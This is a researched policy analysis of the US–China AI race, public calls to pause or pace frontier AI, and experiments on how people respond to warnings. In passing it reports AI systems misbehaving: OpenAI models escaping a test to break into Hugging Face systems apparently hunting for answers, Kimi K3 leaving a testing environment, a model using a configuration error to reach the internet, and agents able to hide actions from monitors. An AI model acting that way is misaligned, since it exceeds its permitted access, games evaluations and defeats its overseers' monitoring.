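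American ideas probably helped form these ambitions. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an online community whose reading lists and heroes come overwhelmingly from Silicon Valley. But these readers mostly took from America the belief that AGI is possible and worth building, rather than the belief that one country must get it first.

Liang's plans don't fit a race for dominance. He told investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the meeting's minutes. He also said that history would abandon anyone who tried to keep AI's profits to themselves. His target was to cut the American lead to six months or even three. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the Americans' work on alignment and security. They may therefore do too little of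 that work themselves, which would be a form of competitive pressure even though they are not trying to come first.

Chinese openness may not last. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do with a Chinese model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos. Beijing could allow an ordinary release, restrict access to ministries and trusted companies, or keep it entirely secret.

A secret programme could already exist. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so outsiders could miss a large amount of computing power. But a government that was pooling chips to reach AGI would have good reason to send some to DeepSeek, which seems to be short of them. Liang told investors that his company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was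 pursuing the Americans with a twentieth of their computing power. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

### How much China spends

China spends far less on AI than America, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates investment in AI infrastructure. A Chinese think tank, whose figures appear in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), also includes the cost of training and running models. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, compares the largest technology companies, while Everlyn and colleagues measure data centres by the power they can draw. The American figure in the first row comes from an article about Rhodium's report in World Journal (世界新聞網), *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*.

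| Estimate for 2026 | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure (Rhodium Group) | $139 billion | about $800 billion | 15–20% |
| All AI spending (The Korea Times) | $220 billion | $840 billion | about 26% |
| Largest technology companies (Wallstreetcn) | $100 billion | over $750 billion | about 13% |
| Data-centre capacity (Everlyn and colleagues) | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | about 43% |

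China looks better in the last row partly because its data centres are much cheaper to build. Capacity is also a poor measure of the quality of the chips inside them.

The closest thing China has to a centralised programme is a plan for the state to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, or about $60 billion a year at Rhodium's exchange rate. The network would serve many users, so it is not a crash programme, but it would give the government more computing power to redirect if it decided to start one.

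Chinese spending is also rising quickly. Rhodium expects investment in AI infrastructure to double in 2026, and four leading start-ups raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of the year, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025. This jump fits the prophecy, but there are ordinary commercial reasons for it. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, spent about $25 billion on capital investment in 2025 and has discussed spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) Its chatbot already has more than 300 million monthly users, and the company wants to expand abroad.

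### Chips, and what each side saw in DeepSeek

American policy has changed Chinese behaviour most clearly over chips. People worried about AI risk helped design America's export controls. After the controls were introduced, regulators in Beijing discouraged companies from buying even the weaker Nvidia chips that America still allowed, and sometimes blocked imports, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*. The regulators wanted to protect China from further sanctions and create demand for domestic chips. China already had this ambition for its chip industry, and had set up a national fund for it in 2014, but the controls made it far more urgent. The controls would have given China a reason to seek independence in chips whatever either government believed about AGI.

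DeepSeek's R1 gave both the United States and China a reason to talk about winning. DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first US export controls. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and ordinary internet users in the two countries discussed R1. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment". A House committee took R1 as evidence that the export controls had gaps. China's state news agency, Xinhua, took it to mean that the controls had failed and that China had taken the lead.

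Like Arbel and Tokson, Liu and Widder think that talk of a race produces the evidence used to support it. Their comparison shows that officials in both countries interpreted the same DeepSeek model to suit policies they already favoured, but not that either country would have spent less otherwise. Many Chinese engineers were less triumphant than Xinhua, pointing out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

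By mid-2026 the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The gap was wider for some dangerous skills. In a British and American study of hacking ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

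A crash programme might eventually produce a sudden acceleration in Chinese AI, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed no sign of one. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the model about six months behind the frontier and noted that its preliminary score on a broad index of capabilities fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend. thezvi also thought Moonshot had trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, which helps a company follow a leader cheaply but wouldn't obviously help it move ahead.

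### A week of warnings

Chinese reactions to American warnings in September 2026 changed within days. On 10 September the news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report that relayed, as news, Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity (translated in Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The same day, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (观察者网 2026), an article from the nationalist news site Guancha, retold an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist at length and in a clearly alarmed tone.

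On 12 September Amodei called for slower development but also for tighter chip controls and an American lead over China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" and that China Daily alleged a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk to preserve American dominance. A foreign ministry spokesman responded by condemning "fearmongering". In another Global Times article, the industry analyst Ma Jihua said that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

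This sequence suggests that Chinese editors objected less to the claim that AI was dangerous than to the claim that China should therefore stay behind. The evidence is only a few articles, and the later ones appeared when there was a policy proposal to attack. But even the critics did not dismiss the danger. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) listed the American companies' recent safety incidents and quoted experts who wanted cooperation. By 15 September the foreign ministry was calling for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026). Xi was due in Washington later that month, which may also explain the gentler tone.

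ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as bad as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason to stay at DeepSeek and give powerful AI to everyone. OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way about Hassabis and Google in 2015. ChinaTalk connects Liu's anger to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system. If that is right, an American safety advocate's talk about China has strengthened at least one rival researcher's commitment to building AGI.

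### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The writer, Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

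The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and wants the United Nations to have a larger role. The essay calls for safety red lines and permanent human control, but also for room to innovate. It does not call for a slowdown. It suggests that countries build trust on easier subjects first, such as disaster relief and public health.

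Chinese officials were concerned about losing control of AI before the American alarm of September 2026. CNA reports that a framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2024 included the risk that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

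Risk advocates may deserve some credit for this. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote a warning with Hinton and other Western scientists in 2023. Real incidents probably mattered too. Qing Yuan writes about models that have already started to escape control, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got out of a British testing environment in August.

Many Chinese officials still worry more about other risks than about extinction. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that the state security minister's essay of 13 September never mentioned extinction. The minister's main fears were social instability and cyberattacks.

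The warnings seem to have spread both concern and rivalry in China. Loss of control is now an official worry, but Beijing has not concluded from it that China must build superintelligence first. American claims that democracies must stay ahead have mainly produced resentment and a stronger wish for independence. Qing Yuan's essay expresses both the concern and the rivalry.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

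Trump and Xi discussed AI while their governments were accusing each other of using it for dominance. In September 2026, in Washington, they created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue's official name is the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the name isn't evidence that either government has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

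The White House gave no starting date for the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Ma Jihua had made a similar accusation against the American companies about ten days earlier. If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, suspicions like these make restraint harder.

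The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* essay appeared. Jacquesthibs reports that Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and that Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has promised to limit the training of more powerful models.

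## What followed public calls to pause or slow AI

Campaigners have called for limits on training powerful models since March 2023. Their appeals have exact dates, so anyone can check what companies and governments did before and after each one. The dates can rule out an appeal as the cause of anything that happened before it, but showing that an appeal caused what came next is much harder.

### The pause letter and Musk's new company

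The Future of Life Institute published its best-known open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

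No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a concession to the letter, which he criticized for lacking technical detail. Google merged its two AI laboratories that month and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the proposed six months, probably more because of OpenAI's lead and the time it takes to train a large model than because of the letter.

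Musk signed the letter, but he was already setting up xAI before it appeared, so it did not give him the idea. The press reported in late February that he was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT, and he incorporated the company in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter appeared. He announced xAI in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. A six-month pause would have helped a newcomer catch up, though he had also been warning about AI since 2014 and may have meant what he signed. He presented xAI as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google, much as OpenAI's founders had once presented OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind. His long-standing fear of AI may therefore have helped to create another competitor.

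Some people who now want to slow AI down opposed a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because researchers would not have known how to use the time. He argues that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

### One sentence about extinction

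On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. It did not call for any specific action, so company leaders could sign it and keep developing AI as before. Anthropic released Claude 2 six weeks later.

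Governments did more. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the three executives on 24 May, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute the same week.

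The British institute grew out of a taskforce that had received £100 million in April, before the extinction statement, partly to build up Britain's own AI capabilities. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to run the taskforce. Hogarth was an investor who had written in the *Financial Times* two months earlier that companies must slow down the race to "God-like AI". His appointment is unusually clear evidence that a public warning affected policy.

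President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not limit training. The warnings very probably contributed to the order, but so did ChatGPT's success and months of lobbying over jobs, bias and fraud. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had also been worried by a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

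Much of this did not last. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The British institute still tests frontier models and is probably the most durable result of the 2023 warnings.

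### A ban that no AI company supported

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

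Six days later Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models before the end of the year. In December Trump signed an order that opposed state AI laws and described America as being in a race with its adversaries for supremacy. None of this looks like a response to the statement, since the models were already well advanced and Trump's allies had been trying to block state laws since the spring. The statement doesn't seem to have slowed the companies either.

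### The employees and the escaped models

Unlike earlier appeals, those of 2026 came from inside the companies. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

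The employees wanted a way to slow AI development but were not asking anyone to use it yet, and some had doubts even about that. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, a Google employee who signed thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. Altman said in an interview the same day that the world might have to pace AI development, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

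A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models had escaped their test environment during a test of hacking ability and were apparently looking for the answers.

The most concrete slowdown of the year followed on 7 August, when OpenAI suspended work on its next model, Astra, until it met new security requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reported on 18 August that the company had stopped testing models for two weeks, had paused training on Astra, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

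OpenAI paused more than three weeks before Amodei's September essay, so the essay can't have been the cause. The employees' statement might have contributed, since two of OpenAI's research leaders had signed it. But OpenAI gave the break-in as its reason and said it was following its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Safety advocates had urged companies for years to adopt such policies, so they may deserve some credit for the pause even if no recent appeal does.

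The pause was short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI resumed work after tightening its security.

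### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The warnings intensified in the week after Astra's release. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The same day, according to Axios, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

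Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of AI agents could pursue a goal fanatically. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, in three steps:

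1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

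Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support that day. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories whether or not customers can use it.

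Amodei also said that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) criticises. That lead may be small. Mint cites a Mozilla report that put the best open models, many of them Chinese, 4.4 months behind the best closed American ones. Unreleased American models may make the true lead longer, but Amodei would probably need either an agreement with China or a much wider lead to gain the extra year or two he hoped for. To widen the lead, he wanted tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft, which helps to explain why the Chinese press attacked the essay.

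Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will obey the Chinese government. Amodei could reply that a careless Chinese project would be dangerous whether or not its AI obeyed, and he does say that Chinese projects would face alignment risks too. Still, his appeal to slow down repeated a central claim of the race narrative, that a rival's lead could bring military domination.

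### "China won't pause"

American leaders responded within days. On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium, saying it would let China overtake America, according to ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). He proposed meeting with the companies to find the right balance. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, so he and Johnson disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

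Trump was harsher. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins," in a post reported in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Vice President Vance was calmer, saying Americans should not be afraid of AI but that it did carry risks.

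On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay but amid the insiders' warnings, Bessent said that China would not pause. He added that even America's defences would not matter if China pulled ahead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. He had been saying much the same for months. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view in June, before the break-in and the employees' statement. Amodei quoted Bessent with approval on the danger of a Chinese lead, so at least some of the influence between them went from Bessent to Amodei.

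On 15 September Bessent told a House committee that the laboratories wanted a waiver of liability in return for slowing down, and that Congress should refuse. This does not match what Amodei had written. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other, not for a waiver of liability for damage. Bessent may have had OpenAI in mind, since FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

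### Four subscribers go to court

Amodei's worry about antitrust law soon proved justified. On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that it is illegal for competitors to agree to offer customers a worse product, and that AI that improves more slowly is worth less to subscribers. As evidence of an agreement, they cite the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September and the employees' statement in July.

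The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but the employees said in July that competitive pressure made this very hard. Their statement is now evidence against their employers. If the plaintiffs win, companies that want to slow down together will need the government's permission. But the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. The suit might discourage them from agreeing on a pace, whatever the court decides.

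### An accord, then a run of new models

Trump changed course, at least in part, within about two weeks. On 29 September he and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. At the same event Trump said that whoever won superintelligence would win, and there would probably be no second place.

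The accord has no legal force and does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But two weeks after dismissing all guardrails except himself, he had endorsed outside evaluation, which was close to Amodei's first step. Bessent's tone also softened. On 3 October, International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he still attacked "alarmism" but accepted that more cooperation with China would be desirable.

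The companies kept releasing models after their heads had agreed to slow down. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, and on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks.

The releases are weaker evidence than they look, because companies spend months training and testing a frontier model, and much of the work on these models probably took place before September. A slowdown that began that month might not affect releases until 2027. But Anthropic could have held back the record-breaking model it released two months after its chief executive called for slower progress.

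In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) thinks his "race to the top" works better when Anthropic leads, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still considers a halt neither possible nor desirable. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI's self-improvement, and pace development at the frontier. He writes that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators and has taken first steps towards voluntarily following the proposal's other principles.

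Outside evaluators can find problems a company has missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reported that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw in the company's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had found the flaws in a pilot review earlier in the year, so they had this kind of access before Amodei's essay.

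Limiting the speed of AI development also requires someone to measure it. Biden's order had relied on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In December, Anthropic published a paper on measuring capabilities in order to pace development.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most ambitious official proposal. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The September warnings also raised concerns about self-improvement, but the compact, as he has outlined it, would not limit how fast AI is developed.

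### The calls as market strategy

Many people doubted the executives' motives. Analysts at PitchBook, a firm that researches private companies, described the safety calls as "tactical market strategies", according to Mint. They argued that audits and slower development would make it harder for start-ups with open models to compete, because small companies can't easily afford to comply. Mint's editorial adds that dramatic hints about AI's power help support high valuations.

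The timing of Amodei's call for everyone to slow down gave doubters grounds for suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in keeping competitors in their current positions. Karpf is willing to assume the concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Musk's xAI, meanwhile, had raised $20 billion to expand its computing and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

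Company lobbying gives the critics a better argument than the share sales do, because a company that wants outsiders to check its work could stop opposing laws that require it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

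Amodei responds that Anthropic has endured accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for years, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also committed the company to evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Altman said that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks, and Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* reports that he put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027 so that the company could focus on safety. If the calls were meant to attract investors, they did not work at first. Technology shares fell on the first trading day after the essay, though a jump in the oil price also contributed.

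Self-interest explains the employees' behaviour less well. Many of them presumably own shares that would be worth less if their company slowed down alone, and Coxon gave up his job to accuse his employer. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an analysis of the September essay, the blogger Alberto takes Amodei at his word because the proposal has weaknesses even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei can also be sincere and still benefit, since a rule that slows every company by the same amount would reduce the danger he fears and keep Anthropic in front.

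### Why the dates cannot settle it

People call for a slowdown when AI is advancing unusually fast, so we should expect a burst of new models after an appeal even if it had some effect. Suppose companies released three major models in the spring and would have released six in the autumn without an appeal. If the appeal persuaded one company to hold a model back, five would appear. Anyone comparing the autumn with the spring would conclude that the appeal had failed or even backfired, although it had prevented a release.

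People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of crediting a warning for a slowdown it didn't cause. The Hugging Face break-in frightened OpenAI into tightening its security, and it was also one of Amodei's two reasons for writing his essay. OpenAI paused in August, but if it had paused in late September, people would probably have credited the essay.

Specific details are better evidence of influence than dates. In an essay, Amodei proposed evaluators with "employee-like" access, and Altman adopted the idea the same day. OpenAI had allowed a pilot review before, but the essay almost certainly led to its public commitment. The essay probably also influenced the clause on outside evaluators in the accord that Amodei signed 17 days later. Hogarth's appointment in 2023 was a similar case. In each case, people who warned about AI got more scrutiny of it, but there is no comparable evidence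 that an appeal delayed a model.

The appeals did provoke talk of winning the AI race. Johnson and Trump were plainly replying to them, and both cited China as the reason to refuse. But Trump had already given the same reason in May for postponing his executive order, and no new programme to beat China followed his outburst. Instead, within two weeks he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

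## Surveys and experiments on how people respond to warnings and race talk

Only a few randomised experiments have tested how people respond to warnings about AI or to talk of a race, but they let researchers isolate the effect of a message, which is impossible using only the dates of public appeals.

### An arms race in four versions

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Their report (GovAI 2019) includes an experiment on race talk. Every participant read that leading analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning, and one group read nothing else. Another group also read that America should invest much more to stay ahead, and read a leaked memo in which a White House security official described a Chinese "21st Century Manhattan Project".

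The remaining two groups read that a race could end in catastrophic accidents with weapons that neither country fully understood. One version quoted Musk, who said competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but could do good if people managed it properly.

| What the group read after the opening | People | Agreed that America should invest more in military AI | Agreed that America should work hard to cooperate with China |
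|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 510 | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 48% | 46% |
| Risk of catastrophe, quoting Musk | 493 | 46% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe, quoting Hawking | 492 | 50% | 51% |

The argument for staying ahead did not raise support for military spending. The warning that quoted Musk lowered support a little. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45, and the share who disagreed with the spending rose from 14% to 20%. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, calls the effect a 27% decrease, which makes it sound larger than it was.

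Even that result may be partly due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two questions, which makes six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. The version with Hawking contained the same paragraph about catastrophe but did not reduce support for spending.

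These results do not support the idea that race talk makes the public want a race, or that a warning about catastrophe backfires. But the comparison group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that claim alone. None of the texts mentioned superintelligence, which most Americans had hardly thought about in 2018. The participants also did not see the problem as a choice between racing and holding back, which is how it is set up in the race models. Their answers about spending and about cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

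### Headlines about extinction

Later experiments have mostly tested fear of AI itself, not talk of a race. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined a different complaint about risk advocates, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. It reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five news headlines about either extinction, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style to keep the tone consistent.

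The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, the headlines also made people rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

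Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whether their own country or a favourite company should build powerful AI first, so their experiments did not test attitudes to racing. Their results fit one step in the argument that advocates' warnings sped up the race, since people who read the warnings came away thinking AI more powerful. But they thought it more capable of destroying people, which is very different from wanting to invest in it.

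*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar shift in the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 51% to 57%. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

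Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, write that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found it fairly convincing to argue that people should worry about AI because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Conservatives, the voters closest to the party then in the White House, did not. The same research found that people supported six policies, including a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

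### Voters want rules, and also want to win

When pollsters make American voters choose between stricter rules for AI and a lead over China, most choose the rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found this in April 2026, and a survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result. TIME reported in 2024 that a large majority were sceptical of racing China without regulation at home. But few voters want to go as far as the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that in June 2026 likely voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation.

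Some of these polls had sponsors with a stake in the answer. A coalition of artists' organisations that wants limits on AI paid for the one described in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Voters also like the idea of leading when the question includes no downside. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for America to be the world leader in AI. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought America was. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. A politician could therefore cite polls to support either racing or regulation.

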